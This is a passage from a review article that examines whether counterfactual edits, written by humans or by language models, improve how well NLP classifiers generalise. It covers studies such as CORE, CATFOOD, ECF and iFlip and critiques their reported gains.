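| People | 91.9 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 92.8 |

On new text, the rewrites did better than the antonym swaps and about as well as human edits, except on Twitter, where human edits were about 1.5 points ahead. The rewrites beat human edits by about a point on SST-2, but that comparison is unreliable because the program's sentiment models had been trained on SST-2, including its test sentences.

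The paper's measurements don't support the idea that variety explains these results. Diversity, measured as the proportion of two-word sequences that are distinct, is 0.49 for human edits, 0.45 for the closer rewrites and 0.38 for the looser ones. The rewrites differ more from their originals than human edits do, but less from one another. They are also more fluent, which may account for some of their benefit.

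Rewrites that differed more from the original didn't help either. Among several candidate rewrites, those most similar to the original gave slightly better results than the least similar on Amazon and Twitter, and about the same on Yelp. Dropping the requirement to keep the original's subject words lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. Increasing the number of closer rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 improved accuracy on the experts' edits but not on Amazon. The gains from human edits had levelled off similarly in inference tasks.

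Only about half of a sample of the closer rewrites had changed sentiment, so the labels were poor. Many of the others presumably had no clear sentiment, because a classifier would learn nothing from labels that were wrong half the time. Better labels might raise the gain, and the comparison with human edits probably understates what looser rewriting can do.

### Edits suggested by retrieved text

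CORE draws its varied edits from text that people have already written. Its search program uses two BERT models to turn texts into lists of numbers. The models are trained on human edits so that an original's list is close to that of its edited version and far from that of a paraphrase. A search therefore tends to find sentences on a similar subject with the opposite label. For film reviews, the program searches about 8 million sentences and passes words from the results to GPT-3, which has to use some of them when it edits the original.

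In one inference example, the hypothesis was that the speaker's taxes are $135. Without the search, GPT-3 inserted "not". Given a sentence the search found, about someone who spent over $2,000 on a computer she would probably never use, GPT-3 wrote that the taxes are "probably over $135".

*CORE* compares several ways to add about 1,700 examples to the full IMDb training set, an increase of 7%. All the rows below except the first use training sets of matched size. The classifier is DeBERTa, a pretrained model in the same family as BERT.

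| Added to IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Experts' IMDb edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| Retrieved sentences, unedited | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 79.3 |
| CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

Comparing the two kinds of GPT-3 edit is the cleanest test of variety, because both use the same editor, reviews and number of edits. Retrieved words raised scores by 2.2 points on Twitter and 2.4 on SST-2, but lowered them by 0.3 on Yelp. CORE had no visible advantage on Yelp even though its search collection includes Yelp reviews, which means the test wasn't entirely new to it.

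CORE's edits also beat human edits on all three ordinary tests, even though many of CORE's labels were wrong. The edits from CORE still depend on human work, because its search program learned from the crowdworkers' edits. The comparison with ordinary data is less trustworthy, because adding 1,700 genuine film reviews should not lower accuracy on SST-2 by 11 points. There may have been a problem with that sample.

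The researchers measured diversity with self-BLEU, which compares the wording of each edit with its original. It is 0.76 for human edits and 0.45 for CORE, but it measures how far the edits are from the originals, not how much they differ from one another. The researchers' count of words tied to one label is a better measure, but the wrong labels distort it in CORE's favour.

For inference, the researchers added about 9,500 edits to MNLI, or 3% of its training data, and no human CAD. Accuracy on SNLI was 83.8% without edits, 82.7% with plain GPT-3 edits and 84.3% with CORE's varied edits. On the challenge set HANS, it was 68.2%, 64.4% and 72.6%. Variety seems to matter more on HANS. But adding a similar number of new pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people revised gave 84.9% on SNLI and 70.9% on HANS, so the varied edits had no clear advantage over ordinary new examples.

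The choice of words also mattered. When a standard keyword search supplied the words, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, below the result without any edits, so new vocabulary alone is not enough to raise accuracy.

### A trial with human editors

CORE also tested whether retrieved text helps people make more varied edits. Mechanical Turk workers were asked to edit the hypothesis in each of 200 MNLI examples. In one condition they saw three retrieved sentences alongside the example, and in the other they saw only the example. Workers in both conditions were told not to rely on negations or antonyms.

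The self-BLEU score was much lower with retrieved sentences (0.09) than without them (0.31). For the hypothesis "You rarely call on the phone, nor webcam", an editor without retrieved sentences changed the meaning to "always call", while an editor who had them wrote that the person runs up a big phone bill.

However, some of the difference may come from who did the editing. The workers who saw retrieved sentences did poor work, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a qualification test. The researchers replaced them with computer science graduate students but kept the crowdworkers in the other condition. The score again measures distance from the original sentence, so an edit can score well by abandoning that sentence. The trial suggests a way to vary human edits, but the researchers did not train a classifier on either set, so it does not show that the method improves generalization.

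### New questions for question answering

*CATFOOD* (Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych, 2023) examined diversity in question answering, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. The researchers trained RoBERTa on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on six other datasets. To make each counterfactual, they used a search program to find other passages related to the question. They kept the passage that led to the most similar question, and a language model wrote a new question and answer for it. Other models then filtered out questions that the passage didn't answer.

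Both the question and the passage change, so these are not minimal edits. Sachdeva and colleagues compared six language models with an earlier program, RGF, which makes smaller changes. In the table, lower similarity means more diversity. The last column is the average gain, in points, over training on SQuAD alone, counting only answers that exactly match the reference as correct.

| Source | Similarity of wording | Similarity of meaning | Average gain |
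|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 0.31 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.1 |
| Alpaca | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| GPT-JT | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| GPT-NeoXT | 0.24 | 0.45 | 4.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 3.0 |
| Flan-UL2 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that more diverse questions improve out-of-domain performance, but their averages give this little support. Questions from the two Flan models are equally diverse by these measures, yet their gains differ by more than a point, and the gains from LLaMA and Alpaca differ by more than two. The correlation between diversity and gain is about 0.25 for wording and 0.35 for meaning. With only seven sources, neither is distinguishable from zero.

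Other differences could explain the results. In samples of 50, about 20% of RGF's questions had errors, compared with fewer than 5% for LLaMA and Flan-UL2. GPT-NeoXT's questions raised accuracy on biomedical questions the most, from 47.9% to 53.2%. The researchers attribute this to medical papers in the model's pretraining data. If they are right, the benefit came from the generator's knowledge rather than from contrast or variety.

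The language models also added roughly 50,000 to 70,000 questions each, and the study doesn't compare them with an equal number of ordinary questions or with human edits. The gains therefore show that the extra data is useful, but not that counterfactual data is better than ordinary data. On NewsQA, whose questions about news articles often require combining several sentences, no source raised the score by even one point.

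### Training that uses the pairs

Ordinary training treats an original and its edit as two unrelated examples. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) proposed using the pair directly in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*. A model first represents each text as a list of numbers. Its gradient is the direction in which those numbers would have to change to move the prediction fastest. If the original is *x* and the edited text is *x′*, the method adds a penalty:

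1 − cos(gradient, *x′* − *x*)

The penalty is zero when the prediction responds most strongly to exactly what the editor changed. Suppose one number represents a review's verdict and another its genre, and an edit changes them from (−1, 3) to (1, 3), a difference of (2, 0). A model that responds equally to both numbers has a gradient in the direction (1, 1) and a penalty of 0.29, while one that responds only to the verdict has no penalty.

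The gradient penalty should help if models fail to detect what changed. It does not help them learn causal features that editors left unchanged, and it may make them rely on those features less. In Joshi and He's linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so the penalty moves all the weight onto the edited features, as training on partial edits already does.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, tried to recover the unedited features with a method called ECF. It adds two penalties to the usual training loss:

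- The first treats originals and edits as two separate environments. It multiplies the model's outputs by a number fixed at 1 and checks whether changing that number would reduce the loss in either environment. If it would, the model is relying on something that works better in one environment than in the other, and the penalty rises.
- The second splits each text's representation into a part that affects the prediction and a part that doesn't. It penalises differences between the original and the edit in the second part, which should discourage the model from using traces of the editing.

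The table gives the average accuracy of models trained with the crowdworkers' edits on three sentiment datasets (SST-2, Amazon and Yelp) and on the two halves of MNLI. The figures come from the extended version of the study, *Unlock the Potential*.

| Task and model | Originals only | Originals and edits | The same data with ECF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
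| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| MNLI, BiLSTM | 35.5 | 34.7 | 36.2 |
| MNLI, BERT | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The last two columns use the same examples and differ only in training method. On MNLI, ECF added 1.2 points for BERT and 1.7 for RoBERTa. The first column is a weak baseline because it uses only the smaller original set, so much of BERT's nine-point rise from that baseline could come from extra data. Earlier studies measured RoBERTa at 70.8% and 73.8% on MNLI with about 8,300 unedited pairs, so ECF's 72.7% is within the range already reached with ordinary data.

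Gains this small also depend on the baseline. BERT averaged 90.1% on sentiment with ECF in both versions of the study, but its average without ECF was 89.0% in the first version and 88.4% in the extended version, so the gain is either 1.1 or 1.7 points. On SST-2 alone, ECF lowered BERT's accuracy by two points in the first version and raised it by 0.2 in the extended version. Neither version reports how much the scores vary between runs. Still, ECF raised the average in all 12 combinations of model and edited dataset, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

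The gains were larger with poor edits. ECF raised RoBERTa's average on sentiment from 81.6% to 87.5% with one set of machine edits and from 83.8% to 88.8% with another. Both results are still below the 90.3% that RoBERTa reached without any edits.

It is unclear whether ECF recovers unedited causal features. In the linear model, these features behave exactly like shortcuts, so the first penalty should discourage both. *Unlock the Potential* argues that originals and edits carry complementary information, and shows that a classifier trained on CAD moves closer to the robust solution when mixed with one trained on originals. When edits reach half the causal signal in the worked example, the best mixture raises the cosine from 0.71 to 0.82. But the mixture restores shortcuts and unedited causal features in equal proportion. Training on more originals than edits could achieve much the same compromise.

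The errors on SST-2 fit the recovery explanation better. ECF more than reversed the small loss that human edits had caused there, raising RoBERTa's accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6%. It also corrected the errors on all five structurally complex sentences that the researchers selected, though its predictions were less confident than those of the model trained only on originals.

### Which explanation the repairs favour

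The evidence slightly favors narrow edits as the explanation for the limited gain. Adding retrieved words, with everything else held constant, raised CORE's scores by more than two points on two of three sentiment tests, while ECF usually added between one and two points for pretrained models. However, nobody checked whether GPT-3's labels were equally accurate with and without the retrieved words. The experiment that removed edit types also supports this explanation, but only on edited text. The looser rewrites and the new questions add little support, because their gains don't follow measured diversity.

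ECF helped with exactly the same edits, so the training method probably matters as well as the variety of edits. But neither more varied edits nor paired training had a clear advantage over an equal number of ordinary examples in natural language inference, where the original gains were weakest.

The two explanations may also overlap, since ECF is meant to compensate for features that editors missed. One could test this by making a narrow and a varied set of edits to the same texts, checking all the labels, and training on each set with and without ECF. If ECF works by recovering missed features, it should help less with the varied edits, which miss fewer features.

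## Whether human edits still help large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used BERT or RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), while many current language models have billions. More pretraining already gives a model more information about which words bear on a label, so human edits may add less. The first sign of this appeared in 2021, but there still seem to be no direct tests of human edits on much larger models.

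### From BERT to RoBERTa

In Joshi and He's size-matched comparison on MNLI, BERT scored 59.7% with unedited pairs and 60.2% with CAD, whereas RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. Scores varied by about one point between runs, with five runs each, so BERT's half-point gain could easily be chance, but RoBERTa's loss is too large for that. RoBERTa's better pretraining added 14 points on unedited data, far more than BERT gained from the edits.

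To explain the difference, Joshi and He cite *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020), which found that larger pretrained models generalise better from minority examples, the few training examples on which a shortcut fails.

The invented set of 100 horror reviews, 20 of them positive, shows how this could work. A model without pretraining may memorise odd details of the 20 positive reviews and still treat "horror" as a negative sign everywhere else. A pretrained model already represents "gripping" and "superb" as similar words, so 20 reviews may be enough for it to rely on praise instead of genre. Editing the other 80 reviews to make them positive would then add little to what the pretrained model could learn from the originals.

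This explains why a gain might disappear, but not why RoBERTa lost almost four points, since redundant examples should do no harm by themselves. The loss probably occurs because each edit in a size-matched comparison takes the place of a new pair that has new language, and RoBERTa may be better than BERT at learning from new pairs. Joshi and He similarly suggest that the edits add few causal features beyond those a stronger model can learn from ordinary SNLI data.

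These results are now mainly of historical interest and were never strong evidence of a trend. They cover only two models, which differ in how much text they were pretrained on, whereas Tu and colleagues' finding is about model size. Other comparisons are mixed. In *PairCFR*, RoBERTa did equally well on MNLI with either kind of data. When Wen and colleagues added human edits to a larger training set, the large version of RoBERTa gained more than the small one. In sentiment analysis, gains tended to shrink as models improved, and BERT had lost only about five points on edited reviews to begin with.

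### Human edits and machine edits as training data

Most recent studies use language models as editors. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) also includes human edits. It introduces iFlip, a method in which a language model edits a text and a separate classifier labels the result. If the label has not changed, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced it. The process stops when the label changes or after five rounds of revision.

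The table compares a classifier trained on originals alone with classifiers trained on originals and edits. The machine edits come from OLMo2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the best result from six kinds of feedback on each test, and choosing the best result favours iFlip. In the inference rows, people or the program edited only the hypotheses.

| Test | Originals only | With human edits | With iFlip edits |
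|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 77.9 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| Amazon reviews (new domain) | 75.0 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| Human-edited IMDb reviews | 50.1 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| SNLI pairs | 40.9 | 58.4 | 44.1 |
| MNLI pairs (new domain) | 34.9 | 52.1 | 36.9 |
| Human-edited SNLI hypotheses | 33.9 | 57.0 | 36.9 |

For sentiment, machine edits worked about as well as human edits, both on edited reviews and on a new domain. For inference, human edits were 14 to 20 points ahead. Wang and colleagues call the advantage of human edits marginal, which fits the sentiment results but greatly understates the difference in inference. A larger editor, LLaMA3.3-70B, still fell short of human edits on inference, with a best result of 37.4% on MNLI.

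The 17-point gain on MNLI from human edits is the largest in any of these studies, but the baseline makes it hard to interpret. The classifier trained on originals had barely learned the task, with accuracy close to the 33% or so expected from guessing. By comparison, in the first experiments with these data, BERT reached 72% on SNLI after training on about 1,700 original pairs. The edits also doubled the training data, and the study did not compare them with an equal number of new pairs. The result fits the earlier finding that edits help most when data are scarce, but it is little evidence of whether they help a model that already performs well.

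Edits to premises showed the more familiar pattern of helping mainly on edited data. Human edits raised accuracy on edited premises from 33.4% to 50.9%, but on MNLI only from 34.9% to 37.5%. On ANLI, the inference dataset written to fool models, both kinds of human edit lowered accuracy, from 35.0% to 30.1% and 33.9%.

The machine edits may have done badly in inference because a classifier, not a person, decided when an edit was finished. In one case, the hypothesis was that a girl is outside, and the program had to revise the premise to contradict it. The language model's first attempt correctly moved the girl indoors, and a human editor could have stopped there. But the classifier labelled the pair neutral, so the program kept revising. After further attempts, the classifier labelled a premise with the girl indoors as entailment.

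Such failures are much rarer for film reviews. With OLMo2-7B as the editor, over 96% of the edited reviews changed the classifier's label, compared with 56% to 66% of the edited premises.

### Human-edited tests in six languages

*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses human edits for testing instead of training. Three language models with 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters wrote counterfactual edits in six languages. These large models were used only to write the edits, and the classifier trained on them was multilingual BERT, a version of BERT pretrained on many languages.

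For natural language inference, the researchers trained the classifier on up to 2,400 original examples from XNLI, a translation of MNLI examples into other languages. Adding the edits doubled the training data. They tested the classifier on ordinary XNLI pairs and on SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' crowdworkers had edited and LLaMA3.3-70B had translated from English. The table shows accuracy after training on originals in all six languages, and the range of changes in accuracy from adding the three models' edits.

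| Language | XNLI, originals only | Change with edits | Human-edited pairs, originals only | Change with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.2 | +1.2 to +2.4 | 38 | −8 to 0 |
| Arabic | 63.2 | +1.6 to +1.9 | 40 | +4 to +8 |
| German | 67.6 | +0.7 to +1.1 | 40 | −8 to 0 |
| Spanish | 68.7 | +1.2 to +2.6 | 38 | −4 to +4 |
| Hindi | 62.0 | −0.9 to +0.4 | 30 | −6 to +8 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | −3.8 to −1.3 | 38 | 0 to +10 |

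When the training data were only in English, the edits lowered accuracy on the English human-edited pairs by 4 to 12 points. The researchers conclude that augmentation makes the classifier less robust on English inference but often helps in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

The human-edited tests are too small to support either conclusion. All their scores are even whole numbers, which suggests 50 pairs per language. A 12-point drop would then be only six pairs, and the standard error at 40% accuracy would be about 7 points. The classifier was also close to guessing before it saw any edits, so it had little robustness to lose. When the researchers instead translated machine-written English edits into the other languages, accuracy on the English human-edited pairs rose by two points, or one pair, whichever model had written the edits.

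The losses on ordinary XNLI pairs in other languages are better supported. After training on English originals and edits, the classifier improved by 1.2 to 3.0 points on English but lost 2.0 to 5.1 points on Arabic and 0.8 to 4.8 on Hindi. A new language differs from a new type of text, but here too the benefit was limited to data similar to the training data.

The study also covers SIB200, a task that sorts sentences into seven topics, such as travel or health. Human annotators created a test set by editing English sentences to change their topic. With English-only training, adding machine edits to the training data raised accuracy on these sentences from 68% to between 82% and 86%. Accuracy on ordinary English sentences went from 83.8% to between 82.8% and 85.9%. The edited test set is again small, but the pattern matches the earlier English experiments, where edits helped much more on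 edited text than on ordinary text.

Poor edits may have limited the gains. The language models sometimes returned the original text unchanged or answered in the wrong language. In a small trial on XNLI, removing these cases raised accuracy by 0.2 points for English and 1.2 for Spanish. The researchers did not remove edits with subtler faults, such as an added "not" that doesn't change the correct label.

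### Machine edits and a model with 12 billion parameters

*Macro* tests augmentation on a much larger model, Gemma3-12B, Google's open 12-billion-parameter language model. Gemma edited the training texts itself, and each edit was meant to change the label Gemma assigned while altering the text as little as possible. The researchers then trained it on pairs of better and worse edits so that it would produce better ones. They used the resulting edits to fine-tune Gemma for topic classification in seven languages, on SIB200 and on TAXI1500, a set of Bible verses. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

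| Training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 49.0 |
| Originals | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| Originals and edits from simple prompting | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| Originals and Macro's edits | 93.1 | 77.2 |

Fine-tuning on the original examples gave large gains, and adding the edits changed accuracy little. The percentages imply about 204 test sentences per language for SIB200 and 111 for TAXI1500. Across the seven languages, Macro's edits therefore corrected a net of about nine predictions out of 1,428 on SIB200 and three out of 777 on TAXI1500. Accuracy on TAXI1500 rose in only three languages. Edits from simple prompting lowered average accuracy on both datasets.

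The researchers say that fine-tuning had left little room for improvement, which is plausible for SIB200, but Gemma still got 23% of the TAXI1500 verses wrong. The gain may also have been small because they kept an edit for training only if Gemma already gave it the intended new label. The model can learn little from such edits. The most informative edits would be those that people and the model label differently, and this filter removes them. Human editors could supply those edits, so the small gain from Macro's edits doesn't mean that human edits would add equally little.

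*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) found a clearer benefit in smaller models, mostly on edited text. The study used reviews that express a separate opinion about each part of a product, such as praise for a laptop's battery and criticism of its screen. A useful edit reverses the opinion of the battery without changing the opinion of the screen. The study's program rewrites only the phrase about the battery, then uses automatic checks to reject edits that are contradictory or also change the other opinion.

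Adding these edits raised accuracy on ordinary reviews from 87.2% to 88.4%, and the score on pairs of original and edited reviews from 62.8% to 74.6%. The model was probably DeBERTa, since its accuracy without edits is the same elsewhere in the paper. Neither score measures performance on a new domain, and the same program seems to have made both the training and test edits. The 11.8-point gain may therefore come partly from the model learning that program's phrasing, much as models trained on crowdworkers' edits had an advantage on test edits by the same pool of workers.

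Simpler edits were less useful. Replacing opinion words with their opposites lowered ordinary accuracy to 86.8% and raised the score on edited pairs only to 64.1%. Word replacement can turn "nice and smooth" into "poor and smooth", which leaves the reviewer's opinion unclear.

### The missing trial with human edits

The most direct test would be to fine-tune a model with several billion parameters on human edits and compare it with the same model trained on an equal number of ordinary examples. No published trial of this kind appears to exist for the film reviews and sentence pairs of Kaushik and colleagues. There also seems to be no controlled trial of these human edits as examples in a prompt, where the model sees a few labelled texts before it classifies a new one and its weights don't change.

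The closest evidence comes from fact verification, where models with 8 billion parameters improved little on new datasets after training on contrasting examples. Programs generated the examples in most of those experiments. One system was trained on VitaminC's human-written claims, but most of its gain came from another component.

It is therefore unknown whether the loss that Joshi and He measured for RoBERTa would grow, shrink or disappear in a larger model. Tu and colleagues' finding suggests that a large model needs fewer edits to stop relying on a shortcut, so edits should help little where ordinary data already contain some counterexamples. They might still be useful where the data contain almost none. The possible harm is equally uncertain, because pretraining may help a large model keep using the causal features that editors left unchanged, but fine-tuning can also adapt it quickly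 to a narrow dataset, including the editors' habits.

Human edits might help as examples in a prompt. A prompt often contains only a few examples, and edits compared best with ordinary data when training sets were small. Placing an original beside its edit could also show exactly where a category begins, which may help with a disputed concept such as sexism. But a prompt with eight pairs covers half as many situations as one with 16 separate examples. A trial could compare prompts of each kind, with the same number of examples in both.

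Any such trial would need new test data. SNLI, MNLI and the crowdworkers' edits have been public for years, so a large model's pretraining data may include them. High scores on them could then come from memorization, whichever examples researchers used for fine-tuning.

### Human edits as tests

Critics of training on human edits have less reason to object to testing on them, because a classifier can't learn an editor's habits from texts it never trains on. Joshi and He, who doubt that current edits help much in training, still used edited pairs to find which kinds of change RoBERTa missed.

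Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets use expert edits of test examples to show whether a model changes its answer when the right label changes.

A model may label an edited example correctly but get the original wrong, so accuracy on the edits alone can be misleading. A stricter score, like the one Chen and colleagues used for pairs, gives credit for an original and its edits only if the model labels all of them correctly. If a model is right on 90% of originals and 80% of edits, with one edit per original, its score on complete pairs can be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

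In 2020, BERT's accuracy was about ten points lower on film reviews the experts had edited than on the originals, and RoBERTa's was 15 points lower on edited BoolQ questions. Fine-tuned models have since done better on the edited reviews. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa came within about a point of human accuracy on the edited reviews after training that included human edits.

None of the four 2026 studies reports how a current large model scores on these contrast sets, so it is unclear how difficult the sets still are. The closest recent result is GPT-5.4 Pro's score of about 87% on claims in which a program had changed the numbers. Rafiuddin and colleagues also tested four older models on their machine-edited product reviews. The last column shows how often each model correctly changed its label for the part of the product that the edit concerned.

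| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Correct change of label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.6 | 61.3 |
| RoBERTa | 85.4 | 66.8 |
| T5 | 84.1 | 70.5 |
| DeBERTa | 87.2 | 72.1 |

All four models scored 14 to 21 points lower on the edits, so fine-tuned models of this size still miss many small changes. Faulty edits probably account for some of the gap. An automatic check found that about 8% of the edits that passed the program's filters did not reverse the intended opinion. A model that correctly kept its label on such an edit would be marked wrong.

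Such mistakes are a good reason to have people write, or at least check, the edits used in tests. In Wang and colleagues' multilingual study, the language models returned the original unchanged for 6.7% of the topic sentences and 2.1% of the inference pairs. A few such errors may do little damage in training data, but they matter more in a test of strong models, because the difference between two models may be smaller than the error rate.

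Testing also needs far fewer edits than training. For a model with 90% accuracy, a test of 500 unrelated edits has a standard error of about 1.3 points, against 4.2 points for 50. At the speeds Gardner and colleagues reported, experts could write 500 edits in roughly 8 to 25 hours. They could also write new edits for each generation of models, which would avoid the risk that the test is already in a model's training data.
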